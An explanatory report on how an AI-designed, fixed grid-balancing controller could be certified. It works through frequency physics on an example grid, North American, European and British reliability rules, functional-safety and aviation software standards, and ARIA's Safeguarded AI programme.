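# Certifying an AI-synthesized controller for electricity grid balancing

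## How a grid is balanced and what an AI-synthesized controller is

Grid balancing means keeping electricity generation equal to demand from one second to the next. A transmission network stores almost no energy, so power stations, batteries and imports must together supply whatever customers are using at that moment. The grid operator is responsible for this balance. In North America the operator is called a balancing authority, in continental Europe a transmission system operator, and in Great Britain it is the National Energy System Operator (NESO). Control room staff do part of the balancing, and automatic controllers handle the adjustments that are too fast for people.

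An AI-synthesized controller is a control rule that an AI system designs and that stays fixed once it enters service. Certifying one means that someone other than the designer examines the evidence about it and accepts it for a stated use. Whether a grid operator could reasonably certify one depends first on what the controller has to achieve and how quickly.

### Why an imbalance moves frequency

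Most large power stations generate electricity with a heavy rotor that turns in step with the grid's alternating voltage, which has a frequency of 50 cycles a second (50 Hz) in Europe and 60 in North America. When customers draw more power than the turbines supply, the rotors immediately make up the difference from their kinetic energy, so they slow down and the frequency falls. A surplus speeds them up and raises the frequency. Engineers call the rotors' kinetic energy inertia and measure it in gigavolt-ampere seconds (GVA·s), which can be treated here as gigajoules.

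The swing equation puts a number on the effect. In words, the rate of change of frequency equals the power imbalance times the nominal frequency, divided by twice the stored energy:

df/dt = f₀ × (P_supply − P_demand) / (2E)

Here f₀ is the nominal frequency and E is the inertia. The factor of 2 comes from a rotor's energy depending on the square of its speed, so a 1% fall in frequency releases about 2% of the energy. With half the inertia, the same loss changes the frequency twice as fast.

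That matters more each year, because wind farms, solar farms and batteries (known as inverter-based resources) connect through power electronics and add no inertia unless they are programmed to imitate it. Bell (2026), in *Review of NESO's frequency containment provisions*, an independent study for the British energy regulator Ofgem, treats inertia as useful but replaceable. A grid can use any other store of energy that is big enough, as long as a controller releases the energy in time.

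### The example grid

Take a 50 Hz system with 30 GW of demand, 150 GVA·s of inertia and a largest expected single loss of 1.8 GW. Call it the example grid. If a 1.8 GW source trips and nothing responds, frequency falls at

50 × 1.8 / (2 × 150) = 0.3 Hz per second

and reaches 48.8 Hz after 4 seconds. By then the rotors have given up 7.2 GJ, a little under 5% of their store.

Great Britain's grid has eight stages of load shedding, the automatic disconnection of customers to stop a fall in frequency. Bell gives 48.8 Hz as the trigger for the first stage. A draft annex to the European Commission's *network code on electricity emergency and restoration* (2016) gives the same figure for Great Britain, with 5% of load disconnected at that point. Continental Europe starts at a higher frequency, 49 Hz. On the example grid, 5% is 1.5 GW, which is less than the loss, so frequency would keep falling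 at 0.05 Hz per second until another stage disconnected more load.

The numbers are close to British ones. The British security standard has used 1,800 MW as its rare, large loss of supply since 2014. As for inertia, Ofgem's *Frequency Risk and Control Report 2025 Authority Decision* (2026) allows NESO to lower the minimum it maintains from 120 to 102 GVA·s, while Bell's review lists higher levels on the days of two real disturbances. The table applies the same 1.8 GW loss, with no response, to each level. (The losses on those two days were different ones.)

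| Inertia (GVA·s) | Where that level occurs | Fall (Hz per second) | Seconds to 49.2 Hz | Seconds to 48.8 Hz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 276 | Great Britain, 14 March 2025 | 0.16 | 4.9 | 7.4 |
| 210 | Great Britain, 9 August 2019 | 0.21 | 3.7 | 5.6 |
| 150 | Example grid | 0.30 | 2.7 | 4.0 |
| 120 | British minimum before the 2026 decision | 0.38 | 2.1 | 3.2 |
| 102 | British minimum under the 2026 decision | 0.44 | 1.8 | 2.7 |

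This calculation slightly underestimates the time, because some motors draw less power as frequency drops. If demand on the example grid fell by a plausible 2% for each hertz lost, the time would be about 5 seconds instead of 4.

### The layers of response

Inertia acts first, without a control signal. It slows the fall in frequency but cannot stop it, because the rotors release energy only while they are slowing down.

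Primary response stops the fall in frequency. Each participating generator or battery measures the local frequency and changes its output in proportion to the deviation, a rule known as droop. Suppose the units on the example grid together add 3.6 GW for each hertz of deviation. After the 1.8 GW loss, frequency settles 0.5 Hz low, at 49.5 Hz, where their extra output matches the loss. A steeper slope, meaning more added output per hertz, would hold frequency closer to 50 Hz. But there is always some delay between measuring and acting, and with that delay a steep slope can make frequency oscillate.

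How far frequency dips depends on how quickly the response builds. If it rises linearly from zero to 1.8 GW over ten seconds, roughly the pace of a conventional power station, the shortfall adds up to 9 GJ and frequency falls to 48.5 Hz, well into load shedding. On a grid with 276 GVA·s of inertia, the same response would have limited the fall to about 49.2 Hz. To stay at or above 49.2 Hz on the example grid, the response must reach full power within 5.3 seconds.

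Batteries can respond in about one second. NESO buys this fast response through Dynamic Containment, and its 2026 decision pairs the lower inertia minimum with another 200 MW of the service. Britain is therefore already replacing some physical inertia with controlled response. NESO estimates that the lower minimum would save up to £96 million a year, mostly because it would pay less often to change which plants run.

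Droop control lets the frequency settle away from its nominal value, and secondary control brings it back. Secondary control is usually automatic generation control, in which a central computer adds up the frequency error over time and sends new set points to selected plants every few seconds until the error is gone. Where neighbouring grids connect, it also corrects the flows between them. Restoring the frequency takes minutes and frees the primary reserve for the next loss.

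The last stage is dispatch, in which people and markets decide which plants run over minutes, hours and days. Even in an emergency, people respond slowly compared with the frequency changes that the swing equation describes. National Grid ESO's *The Serviced Grid Code* (2023) requires a British network company to begin disconnecting customers within two minutes of receiving an order and to finish within five, at least for the first 20% of its demand. By comparison, the example grid reaches automatic load shedding in 4 seconds.

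### Where an AI-designed controller could sit

The inertia of a steel rotor is fixed, but every other layer of balancing follows a rule that somebody chose. Inertia also has a software counterpart. NESO defines "active inertia power" as the power that a grid-forming plant, typically a battery with suitable controls, exchanges with the system when frequency changes. An AI could design the rule for that exchange, the droop response of a fleet of batteries, or the central computation in automatic generation control.

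An AI-synthesized controller could also handle dispatch. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the founding document of a British research programme, lists real-time power dispatch among the programme's candidate applications. The University of Oxford's *SAGEflex* project, funded by the programme, studies the small devices at the edge of the grid. There are too many of them for one central computer to dispatch, so researchers have turned to learned agents that coordinate among themselves. According to the project, grid operators have not adopted these agents because the agents lack safety guarantees.

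The layers pose different problems for an assessor. A droop controller has a narrow task and few inputs, so its job is easy to specify, but a mistake takes effect before anyone can step in. A dispatch controller leaves people minutes to object, but its decisions involve hundreds of plants and many network limits, so correct behaviour is much harder to define. Bell also raises the concern that operators may install the same fast software at many sites, so that one design error is present at all of them. This applies whether or not AI produced the software. Rotors don't share such a failure, and a rotor keeps releasing energy as long as it stays in step with the network, whereas a battery can run out.

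### Code, trained networks and live agents

"AI-designed" could mean several things, and they are not equally open to inspection.

An AI system might write the controller as explicit code, perhaps a few hundred lines of formulas and thresholds that an engineer can read. The AI has no further role once the code is written. Or the design process might train a neural network, a function with thousands or millions of numerical weights that turns measurements into power commands. The network gives the same outputs whenever its inputs and internal state are the same, but an engineer can learn very little about why by reading the weights. A live agent differs from both because a general-purpose AI reads logs and messages, chooses actions and changes its plan during operation.

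The term "AI-synthesized controller" covers the code and the trained network, but not the live agent or a network that keeps learning in service. It is limited to fixed controllers so that the controller in service is the same one the assessor examined. A live agent is not fixed, and its inputs are so open-ended that nobody could list the situations to check.

This division of labour also reduces how much we need to trust the designer. *How AI Can Prevent Blackouts* (Dalrymple, 2025) describes powerful general models that produce narrow applications for one particular grid. Each application enters service only after a separate program has checked a proof about it. The general model may be opaque or wrong, but a sound check will reject a bad proof.

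### What the assessor has to accept

A claim that a controller is safe has no definite meaning until three things are fixed. One is the specification, which defines exactly what the controller must achieve and what it must never do. For the example grid, it might require that frequency never falls below 49.2 Hz and that, after any dip, it is back above 49.5 Hz within 60 seconds. Bell understands these limits to be British operating practice for large losses.

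The grid model is a set of equations that represents the real grid. The swing equation, one of the simplest, treats the whole country as one rotating mass. NESO's analysis of minimum inertia uses a model of this kind. Such a model runs fast, but it can't show how frequency differs from place to place after a real fault, when load-shedding relays may trip in one region but not in another. Detailed models of the British network have a thousand or more nodes. Choosing between a simple model and a detailed one is a matter of judgement that can't be settled by proof.

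The disturbance set lists the conditions the guarantee assumes, for instance a single loss of up to 1.8 GW with inertia of at least 150 GVA·s. It also includes starting conditions. NESO's simulations begin at 49.85 Hz. According to its team's count, frequency was above that level 99.4% of the time between January and November 2025, so the assumption does not cover the remaining 0.6%.

Given these, the claim becomes a mathematical statement that the grid model with this controller attached meets the specification for every disturbance in the set. Dalrymple prefers a probabilistic version, in which the chance of an unsafe outcome stays below a stated bound for every starting condition in a given family. In both versions, the specification refers to what happens on the grid. A rule about the controller's outputs alone would not be enough, because an output that is acceptable in itself can still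 be wrong for the grid's current state.

A certificate is a mathematical object whose validity implies the claim and which someone other than its author can check. The example grid allows a very simple one. Frequency can fall 0.65 Hz from 49.85 Hz before it reaches 49.2 Hz, and each hertz corresponds to 6 GJ, so the energy shortfall can total at most 3.9 GJ. Suppose the designer supplies a table of the least power the controller is sure to deliver at each moment after a loss. Anyone can subtract these values from the lost power, add up the shortfall over time and compare the total with 3.9 GJ, without knowing how the designer arrived at the rule. Much of the difficulty is in justifying the table's entries. Lyapunov functions and barrier certificates serve the same purpose for more complex models. They may be very hard to find but are usually far easier to check.

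A certificate holds only under the grid conditions it assumes. In the same example, the allowance shrinks from 3.9 to about 2.7 GJ at 102 GVA·s, so a certificate that relied on the larger figure no longer applies, even though the controller is unchanged.

So a valid certificate does not settle whether to use the controller. Somebody still has to judge whether the specification requires the right behaviour, and whether the model and the disturbance set are close enough to the grid in question. Certification in this wider sense already happens on grids, for decisions that don't involve AI. NESO's *Frequency Risk and Control Report 2025* (2025) proposed the lower inertia minimum of 102 GVA·s based on NESO's own simulations. Ofgem commissioned Bell to review them and refused approval in December 2025. Bell broadly agreed that Britain could run with less inertia, but found the evidence too unclear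 to give others full confidence in the level of risk. NESO kept the same figure but came back with clearer validation of its simulations and a longer trial, at least ten weeks instead of five, and Ofgem approved the policy in May 2026.

### Where the proposal comes from

The proposal to scrutinize AI-designed grid controllers in this way owes much to the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public body that funds speculative research. David Dalrymple set out ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme in a programme thesis in early 2024. Under it, advanced AI would help experts write mathematical models, search for proofs and train controllers, and a "gatekeeper" would allow a controller into service only after its proof had passed a check. Grid balancing was first on his list of possible demonstrations.

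ARIA committed £59 million to the programme over four years, and part of the argument for it was financial. ARIA's *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024) put the cost of balancing Britain's grid at £7 billion for 2022/3. Dalrymple's article a year later gives the cost as just over £3 billion a year, so the two figures presumably count different things. Saving 2% of even the smaller figure would cover the programme's whole budget in a year.

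The plan then changed because general AI models improved faster than Dalrymple had expected. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), he explains that the agency stopped choosing a team to build specialised machine learning for the programme because he now expected ordinary frontier models to acquire many of the needed skills anyway. His successor as director, Ammann, published a second thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, in May 2026. In it, she moves the £18 million meant for that work into tools for writing and checking proofs, and makes cybersecurity the first application. She lists energy among the domains to attempt as the tools mature, and for such systems she has in mind certifying a controller together with its runtime monitor and a backup.

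ARIA's public programme page, *Safeguarded AI*, still lists grid balancing as a possible demonstration. But the agency has dropped the planned second funding call for physical systems such as grids, and is spending £22 million on eight cybersecurity projects. First-phase projects will run to their scheduled end, and a few may get extensions. The programme closes at the end of 2027, and ARIA no longer has a funding call that would take an AI-synthesized controller to a working grid.

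## What reliability standards require of whoever balances the grid

Reliability rules apply to a controller on a working grid regardless of who or what designed it. In North America, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes the reliability standards. Once the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them, they are mandatory in the United States, and a breach can bring a fine. The European Union has a 2017 regulation called the System Operation Guideline. Great Britain combines statutory frequency limits, a security standard and a risk report from the National Energy System Operator (NESO).

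Most of these rules measure what happens on the grid or what a power plant can do. Few of them require anyone to approve a control algorithm before it enters service.

### North America: scoring the results

Many balancing authorities share each of North America's two largest grids, so a standard has to separate one authority's mistakes from its neighbours'. It does so with the area control error (ACE), measured in megawatts. Leaving out small corrections,

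ACE = (actual − scheduled net exports) − 10B × (actual − scheduled frequency)

B is the balancing authority's frequency bias, a negative number in megawatts per 0.1 Hz that represents how strongly its area responds to a change in frequency. A negative area control error (ACE) means that the area is supplying too little power. Automatic generation control adjusts generation to keep ACE near zero.

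NERC's *Real Power Balancing Control Performance*, known as BAL-001-2, uses ACE in two requirements. One is a yearly score called CPS1, which must be at least 100% over every 12 months. For each minute, the authority divides its average ACE by −10B and multiplies the result by the average frequency error. It averages these products over the year and divides by the square of a target frequency bound, ε, to get a compliance factor, CF. Then

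CPS1 = (2 − CF) × 100%

The bound is 0.018 Hz for the eastern grid, 0.0228 Hz for the western, 0.030 Hz for Texas and 0.021 Hz for Quebec.

Suppose an eastern authority with a bias of −100 MW per 0.1 Hz runs 50 MW short for one minute while frequency is 0.02 Hz low. The product is (−50 / 1,000) × (−0.02) = 0.001. Dividing by 0.018² gives 3.09, so that minute scores −109%. If frequency had been 0.02 Hz high instead, the same shortfall would have scored 509%, because it would have helped bring frequency down.

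The example grid has a single operator and no neighbours, so ACE divided by −10B is just the frequency error, and CF is the average squared error divided by ε². NERC sets no ε for a 50 Hz system, so the example uses the Texas value of 0.030 Hz. If the root-mean-square error over the year is 0.025 Hz, CF is 0.69 and CPS1 is 131%.

Suppose the controller now fails once and leaves frequency at 49 Hz for 30 minutes, below the 49.2 Hz limit in the example specification. Each of those minutes adds 1 / 0.03², or 1,111, to a total that is divided by the 525,600 minutes in the year. The failure lowers the grid's score for the year by about 6 percentage points, to 124%, which is still comfortably compliant.

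The other requirement in BAL-001 is that an authority's ACE may not exceed a limit for more than 30 consecutive minutes. The limit tightens as frequency moves further from its target. For a grid with one operator, it corresponds to a frequency error of 3ε, here 0.09 Hz. The imagined failure is eleven times larger than that, but it ends after exactly 30 minutes and so breaks neither requirement. Missing data leaves another gap, because a minute with less than half of its frequency samples valid is excluded from the calculation and restarts the 30-minute count.

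BAL-001 measures routine regulation, and other standards deal with sudden losses. NBEUB, the energy regulator in New Brunswick, Canada, lists BAL-001-2, BAL-002-3, BAL-003-2 and BAL-005-1 among the standards that apply there.

BAL-002 requires the authority to return its ACE to zero within 15 minutes of a large loss, or to its earlier value if that was negative. The authority must also plan for enough reserve to cover its most severe single loss, which is 1.8 GW on the example grid. The half hour at 49 Hz would have breached the 15-minute limit if a power station trip had caused it. But the example grid reaches load shedding in 4 seconds, so a controller can meet the limit whether it prevents load shedding or only recovers afterwards.

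BAL-003 is the standard that comes closest to measuring the first seconds after a disturbance. NERC selects a few dozen disturbances a year and compares conditions just before each one with conditions 20 to 52 seconds after it to calculate the balancing authority's response in megawatts per 0.1 Hz. The authority's median response for the year must meet its assigned obligation. With 25 events, an authority could meet its obligation in 13, do nothing in the other 12, and pass.

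NERC's *Reliability Standard BAL-005-1* governs the measurements used to calculate ACE. It requires frequency meters accurate to 0.001 Hz and available for 99.95% of each year, which permits about 4.4 hours of outage. An authority that cannot calculate its ACE for more than 30 minutes must tell its reliability coordinator, which oversees a wider area, within 45 minutes of losing the calculation. For certification, an assessor can put these figures straight into the disturbance set as the sensor errors and gaps that a controller has to tolerate.

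A balancing authority uses system logs and calculation output to show that it complied with BAL-001, and it keeps these records for the current year and the previous three. Because this evidence comes from operation, a controller that has never run on the grid has no CPS1 score. Even a good score is weak evidence of how a controller will handle rare events.

### Europe: frequency targets and tests of plant

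The System Operation Guideline also sets separate targets for frequency itself in each synchronous area, a region whose generators all turn in step. The values below are those the European Commission adopted in 2017, when the guideline still covered Great Britain.

| Target | Continental Europe | Great Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Standard frequency range | ±0.05 Hz | ±0.2 Hz |
| Time allowed outside that range | 15,000 minutes a year | 15,000 minutes a year |
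| Largest momentary deviation | 0.8 Hz | 0.8 Hz |
| Largest deviation after frequency settles | 0.2 Hz | 0.5 Hz |
| Return to within 0.5 Hz | not used | 1 minute |
| Time to restore frequency | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |

The British column matches the specification used for the example grid, so an assessor could take a specification's main limits from existing rules. The allowance of 15,000 minutes, nearly 3% of the year, has the same weakness as CPS1. The limit on momentary deviation is far more suitable for a mathematical proof because it applies to a single event.

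The guideline also defines a reference incident, the largest disturbance the grid must withstand. For continental Europe, this is a sudden imbalance of 3,000 MW in either direction. For smaller areas, it is the largest imbalance that a single event could cause, such as the loss of one generating unit or one undersea link. Transmission system operators must hold enough fast reserve to cover the reference incident. In continental Europe and the Nordic countries, they may also use a probabilistic calculation to size the reserve, with the aim that it falls short no more than once in 20 years.

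Before a power station or battery can sell reserve, it must pass a test called prequalification. The provider applies to its transmission system operator and shows that its equipment meets the technical requirements. In continental Europe, a unit that provides the fastest reserve must deliver half of its promised power within 15 seconds of a 0.2 Hz deviation and all of it within 30 seconds. A common check is to feed the unit an artificial frequency signal and record its response.

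An AI-designed droop controller would have to go through prequalification, or approval in advance. The prequalification test checks the controller's response but not its internal workings, and it is only as strict as the grid it was written for requires. On the example grid, a response that rose steadily to 1.8 GW over 30 seconds would leave an energy shortfall of 27 GJ. At 6 GJ per hertz, that would lower the frequency by 4.5 Hz if load shedding did not start long before then. Continental Europe can accept such a slow response because its inertia is many times larger.

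The operator must reassess a unit at least every five years, and also when its equipment changes or the provider modernises it. A provider could retrain a neural network controller without changing any physical component. Unless the operator treats the new weights as a change of equipment, the next test might be years away.

### Great Britain: an accepted level of risk

British law requires grid frequency to stay within 1% of 50 Hz (49.5 to 50.5 Hz), except in exceptional circumstances. The Frequency Risk and Control Report sets out which losses NESO must guard against and how much risk is acceptable. In its first edition, in 2021, the acceptable risk was a fall below 49.2 Hz about once in 22 years and a fall to 48.8 Hz about once in 270 years. The policy in a later edition, which Ofgem approved in May 2026, has a minimum inertia of 102 GVA·s.

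Rates like these are closer to what a certificate needs than a yearly average is, because they describe the rare events that matter and can be turned into a bound on the probability of failure. But they are hard to confirm by observation. If the frequency fell to 48.8 Hz once in 270 years, a ten-year record would contain no such falls about 96% of the time, and very probably none even if the true rate were five times higher. NESO therefore has to rely on simulation, and Bell and Ofgem questioned the quality of its simulations in 2025.

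NESO must keep the grid's inertia at or above the minimum whichever controllers are running, so a designer's guarantee for Britain should cover inertia down to that minimum.

### Exceptions that reach the control rule

In a 2026 notice, FERC calls the cybersecurity standards results-based and says they "do not specify a technology or method to achieve compliance". The balancing standards also largely leave the method open. However, some rules constrain the controller more directly, and one of them would restrict an AI designer considerably.

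In continental Europe and the Nordic countries, the System Operation Guideline requires the frequency restoration controller, the European counterpart of automatic generation control, to have proportional-integral behaviour. This means that its output combines a term proportional to the present error with a term that adds up past errors. The controller must also keep the accumulated term from growing so large that it causes overshoot. An AI could choose the settings of such a controller or write its code, but a neural network that maps measurements to commands arbitrarily would probably not qualify, however well it performed.

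British contracts for fast response prescribe behaviour differently. A battery providing Dynamic Containment must follow a set curve of output against frequency, delivering almost nothing close to 50 Hz, 5% of its contracted power at a deviation of 0.2 Hz, and all of it at 0.5 Hz. The provider may use any software that follows the curve. Because the response to frequency is already fixed, an AI designer is left to work on other matters, such as recharging the battery without breaking the contract.

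North America has a procedure for reviewing automatic control logic in advance, but it doesn't apply to balancing. Standard PRC-012-2 covers remedial action schemes, which detect a predefined condition, such as the loss of a particular line, and respond by disconnecting generators or customers. Before switching on a new or functionally changed scheme, its owner must submit the design to the reliability coordinator and resolve every reliability problem the coordinator finds. NERC's definition of these schemes expressly excludes generator controls, including automatic generation control and speed governing. If NERC wanted prior review of AI-synthesized balancing controllers, it could start by changing that definition.

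### Software changes, suppliers and models

Rules about software come mainly from NERC's Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards, which cover cybersecurity. In March 2026, FERC approved 11 revised CIP standards in Order No. 919 (FERC, 2026). They include CIP-010-5, on configuration changes, and CIP-013-3, on supply chain risk. NERC's timetable makes them mandatory in the United States in July 2028, but companies may adopt them earlier.

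The current version of CIP-010 requires a company to keep a record of the software on its more important systems and to authorise any change to it. For the highest-impact systems, including the control centre of a grid as large as the example, the company must normally test a change before making it. Replacing a controller or its trained weights would very likely trigger these steps. But the company only has to test that security protections still work after the change, not that the new controller still balances the grid.

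CIP-013 has a similar limit. It requires the company to plan for risks from its suppliers, for example by checking that software is authentic and has not been tampered with. A controller could pass every such check and still contain a design error made by its supplier. The standard does help an assessor confirm that the installed file is the certified one, and a certificate means little without that confirmation.

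Under the older rules, a company whose equipment could not meet certain security requirements had to apply for an exception. NERC proposed to let companies decide this for themselves and document it, and gave as an example a firmware-based "black box" device that can hardly be configured. Here, "black box" means equipment that cannot carry out a security measure, so a neural network would not qualify merely because nobody can interpret it. In Order No. 919, FERC accepted the change on the condition that NERC write clear criteria and collect mandatory reports, but did not require an approval process like the old one.

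In Order No. 918, published the same day, FERC (2026) notes that most of the relevant computer systems count as low-impact and face fewer requirements, but warns that a coordinated attack on many of them could have a much larger effect. The order approves CIP-003-11, a standard that adds user authentication and the detection of malicious traffic at such sites. The shared design error that Bell warns of would also affect many systems at once, and neither measure would detect it. Georgoulis reports in *CIP Roadmap* that NERC found grid operation increasingly depends on low-impact systems, including smaller inverter-based plants.

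Morgan Lewis' *Rethinking CIP Compliance for Cloud and Emerging Technologies* (2026) reports that NERC is exploring a parallel "100-series" of CIP standards better suited to cloud and third-party systems. The new series could affect a central controller that runs on a supplier's computers.

The standards on modelling are more directly relevant to whether a guarantee is believable. FERC (2026) approved a group of them in an order published in February 2026, in response to wind, solar and battery plants cutting their output or tripping during disturbances. MOD-033-3 requires planners to compare their simulations with the grid's actual behaviour at least once every 24 months, both in steady conditions and during a disturbance. MOD-026-2 covers how dynamic models, the equations that represent how equipment responds over time, are checked. The wider programme also calls for recording equipment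 at inverter-based plants, so that planners can test models against real events.

These rules are useful to an assessor because they require somebody to check grid models against the grid's actual behavior. However, MOD-033 covers planning models, and a proof will usually need a simpler model. An assessor would still have to show that the simpler model's predictions are at least as pessimistic as those of the validated one. The two years allowed between checks is also a long time on a grid where new batteries connect every month.

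### The operator's final say

NERC assumes in both its standards and its statements on AI that a person is in charge. Standard TOP-001 requires each balancing authority to act, or instruct others to act, to keep its area reliable. Standard PER-003 requires the people in the authority's real-time control positions to hold a NERC certificate. None of this forbids automatic control, which has balanced grids for decades, but an authority can't excuse a failure by blaming the software.

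By April 2024, NERC had publicly shown interest in AI for balancing. Its *Comments of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation*, sent to the US Department of Energy, list load frequency control among the tasks that AI might improve. The list is weak evidence of a considered policy, because NERC called it a preliminary view and drew it from public material, including slides from 2016 and some AI-generated text.

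A white paper on AI in real-time operations, which NERC published in November 2024, is more definite and says the human operator should have the final say over actions that an AI generates. This is practical for dispatch, but primary response acts too fast for anyone to approve each action. There, the operator has to exercise authority by deciding beforehand whether the controller may run and within what limits, and by being able to switch to a backup.

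The white paper also excludes from its scope vendors' use of generative AI to design their systems, which is how an AI-synthesized controller would come about. If a vendor used a general model to write a new generation control algorithm and sold it as ordinary fixed software, the paper's advice on AI would not cover the design process. The balancing and CIP standards would apply as they do to any other product.

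Ofgem issued guidance in May 2025 on the ethical use of AI in the energy sector. It sets out good practice on governance, risk and staff competence, intended to make AI safe, secure, fair and sustainable. Companies can use it to organise their own decision about a controller, but it doesn't create a procedure for Ofgem to approve one.

More recent work in North America has mostly addressed other aspects of AI. NERC's CIP Roadmap of January 2026 reviews the security standards against new risks, including AI. A July 2026 presentation on the roadmap by Texas RE (2026), which enforces NERC's standards in Texas, includes a survey of risks in which attacks on AI tools rank 18th, well below cloud compromise and equipment past its supported life.

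The most urgent new rules concern AI as a consumer of electricity. *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption* (Walton, 2026) describes proposed standards for computing sites that draw 50 MW or more and connect at 100 kV or above. *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (Patel, 2026) explains that NERC took its proposal to FERC in November amid concern about how sudden transfers of large loads affect grid stability. These sites add to the disturbances a balancing controller must handle. A data centre that drops off the grid leaves a surplus of power, which a guarantee for lost generation alone would not cover.

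## What safety standards and AI law require of the controller

Safety standards and AI law apply to the controller as a product and cover how its developer specified, built and checked it, whereas reliability rules mostly cover the grid's behaviour. The main safety standard for industrial equipment is IEC 61508 (second edition, 2010), from the International Electrotechnical Commission. It is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it, and the balancing standards do not require it.

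### IEC 61508: target failure rates

IEC 61508 covers functional safety, the part of safety that depends on an electronic system acting correctly, such as closing a valve when pressure rises. The developer starts from a hazard and works out how far the system must reduce the risk, which gives a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4. For a function that runs continuously or has to act more than once a year, each level corresponds to a range for the rate of dangerous failures.

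| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Roughly one failure in |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 11 to 110 years |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 110 to 1,100 years |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,100 to 11,000 years |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 11,000 to 110,000 years |

If the example grid adopts the British tolerance of one fall to 48.8 Hz in 270 years, the limit is about 4 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, which is in the SIL 2 range. But frequency can also fall to 48.8 Hz when the controller works perfectly, for instance if two large power stations trip together. If the operator allows controller faults to cause only a tenth of the tolerated falls, the controller's target becomes one in 2,700 years, which is in the SIL 3 range.

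No operating record is long enough to confirm such a rate. Engineers calculate hardware failure rates from data on how often components break. Software fails when an input exposes a design mistake, rather than from wear, and there is no accepted way to calculate how often that will happen. IEC 61508 therefore requires more rigorous development methods at each higher level. A SIL 3 rating for software describes how carefully people developed it, and the failure rate is inferred from that.

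The standard sets out a lifecycle that starts with hazard analysis, moves through safety requirements, design, coding, testing and validation of the finished system, and ends when the equipment is retired. Developers must be able to trace each safety requirement to the code that implements it and the test that checks it. Before making a change, they must work out which parts it affects, then repeat the relevant checks. Part 3, on software, grades techniques by SIL, recommending formal proof at SIL 2 and 3 and highly recommending it at SIL 4.

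Neural networks fit this scheme badly. An engineer can't point to the weights that implement "keep frequency above 49.2 Hz", so the requirement can be traced only as far as the training process. Test coverage, the share of the code that tests have run, is also much less informative. Many networks only multiply, add and compare numbers in a fixed order, so one test can run every line of the program while showing almost nothing about other inputs. Retraining can alter every weight, so even a small correction may require the developer to repeat all the checks.

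A controller that an AI writes as explicit code avoids most of these problems, because an engineer can read, trace and test it in the usual way. IEC 61508 would most naturally treat the AI like a compiler, as a development tool whose output becomes part of the product. The developer then needs either evidence that the tool is dependable or measures that catch its mistakes, and only the second option is realistic for a general-purpose AI.

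### The AI supplements to IEC 61508

BSI, the British standards body, acknowledges that general functional safety standards do not fully cover AI, which makes AI hard for industry to adopt. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), known as TR 5469, was a first attempt to fill the gap. It distinguishes AI used inside a safety function, such as a trained network that controls batteries, from AI used to design one, which includes AI-written code. It also covers conventional safety functions that guard AI-controlled equipment.

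TR 5469 also sorts AI technology into three classes by how well existing methods can handle it. Developers can apply current safety standards to Class I, while Class II needs additional measures. For Class III, no known set of measures is enough. A small fixed network with a mathematical bound on its output might qualify as Class II, though the developer would have to argue for that. TR 5469 is a technical report, so it contains no requirements that a product could pass or fail.

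ISO/IEC TS 22440, a successor to TR 5469 in several parts, is meant to supply requirements where TR 5469 gives advice. According to DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, the German standards body's page for Part 1, that part will set requirements for AI that designs, develops or verifies safety functions, to be used alongside existing safety standards. TR 5469 does not cover AI used for verification, so this addition matters for a controller whose proof also comes from an AI. DIN still lists Part 1 as a project. Voting on the committee draft of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, which contains worked examples, closed on 11 April 2026. Until the series is published, an assessor has to combine IEC 61508 with the advice in TR 5469.

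### Aviation: when a proof can replace a test

Aviation offers a more developed precedent. DO-178C, which the American standards body RTCA published in 2011, is the usual route to approval for aircraft software in the United States, and Europe has an identical text. The standard grades software from A to E by the consequences of failure and, like IEC 61508, assigns no failure rate to the code. At level A, where a fault could be catastrophic, developers must meet 71 objectives, which include testing that every condition in a decision can change that decision's outcome by itself.

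The DO-333 supplement allows developers to meet many of these objectives with formal methods, or mathematical analysis of a precisely defined model. The method must be sound, meaning it never reports a false property as true, and the developer must justify every assumption. A proof about source code also needs evidence that the compiled program preserves the property. Airbus replaced some unit tests with proofs on the A380 before DO-333 appeared.

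A proof is most useful when there are too many cases to test. A controller with ten inputs, each with 100 possible values, has 10²⁰ input combinations. Testing them all at a million per second would take about three million years, whereas a proof can cover them together.

DO-333 still requires some tests of the compiled program on its real hardware, because a proof about the code can be valid and still assume the wrong timing. On the example grid, suppose the code orders battery output to rise steadily to 1.8 GW over the first second after a loss, and a proof shows that the energy shortfall is 0.9 GJ, well inside the allowance of 3.9 GJ. A test then reveals that the communications link delays every command by two seconds, which the proof did not account for. The delay adds 3.6 GJ, and frequency falls to 49.1 Hz, below the 49.2 Hz limit.

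### Why the checker needs qualification and the author does not

DO-178C requires developers to qualify a tool when it replaces a required step and nobody verifies its output. To qualify a tool, they must show evidence that it does the job they rely on it for. They don't need to qualify a code generator if they fully verify its output. DO-178C also doesn't require human programmers to hold a licence, and relies instead on checks of what they write.

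A proof checker is itself the check, so if it accepts a faulty proof, the error may reach the aircraft. But the rules are less strict for a checker, which can only miss errors, than for an unchecked code generator, which can introduce them. For level A software, a generator whose output goes unchecked needs the strictest of five qualification levels, and a verification tool needs one of the two least strict.

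This division suits AI-synthesized controllers. Qualifying a frontier model at the strictest level would mean tracing its behaviour to detailed requirements, which nobody knows how to do. A proof checker, by contrast, can be a few thousand lines of conventional code. But the model that writes the controller is exempt from qualification only if the checks cover everything that matters. A proof about frequency does not rule out unrelated functions in the code that nobody asked for. A person still has to review the specification, particularly if the AI wrote that too.

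An aviation authority decides whether the evidence is good enough before an aircraft carries passengers. Grids have no equivalent authority, so a grid operator could ask suppliers for the same evidence but would have to judge it itself or hire someone who can.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, a general law on AI, entered into force in August 2024. Annex III classifies an AI system as high-risk if it is intended as a safety component in the management and operation of electricity supply. The Act does not apply to British operators unless their AI is also used in the EU.

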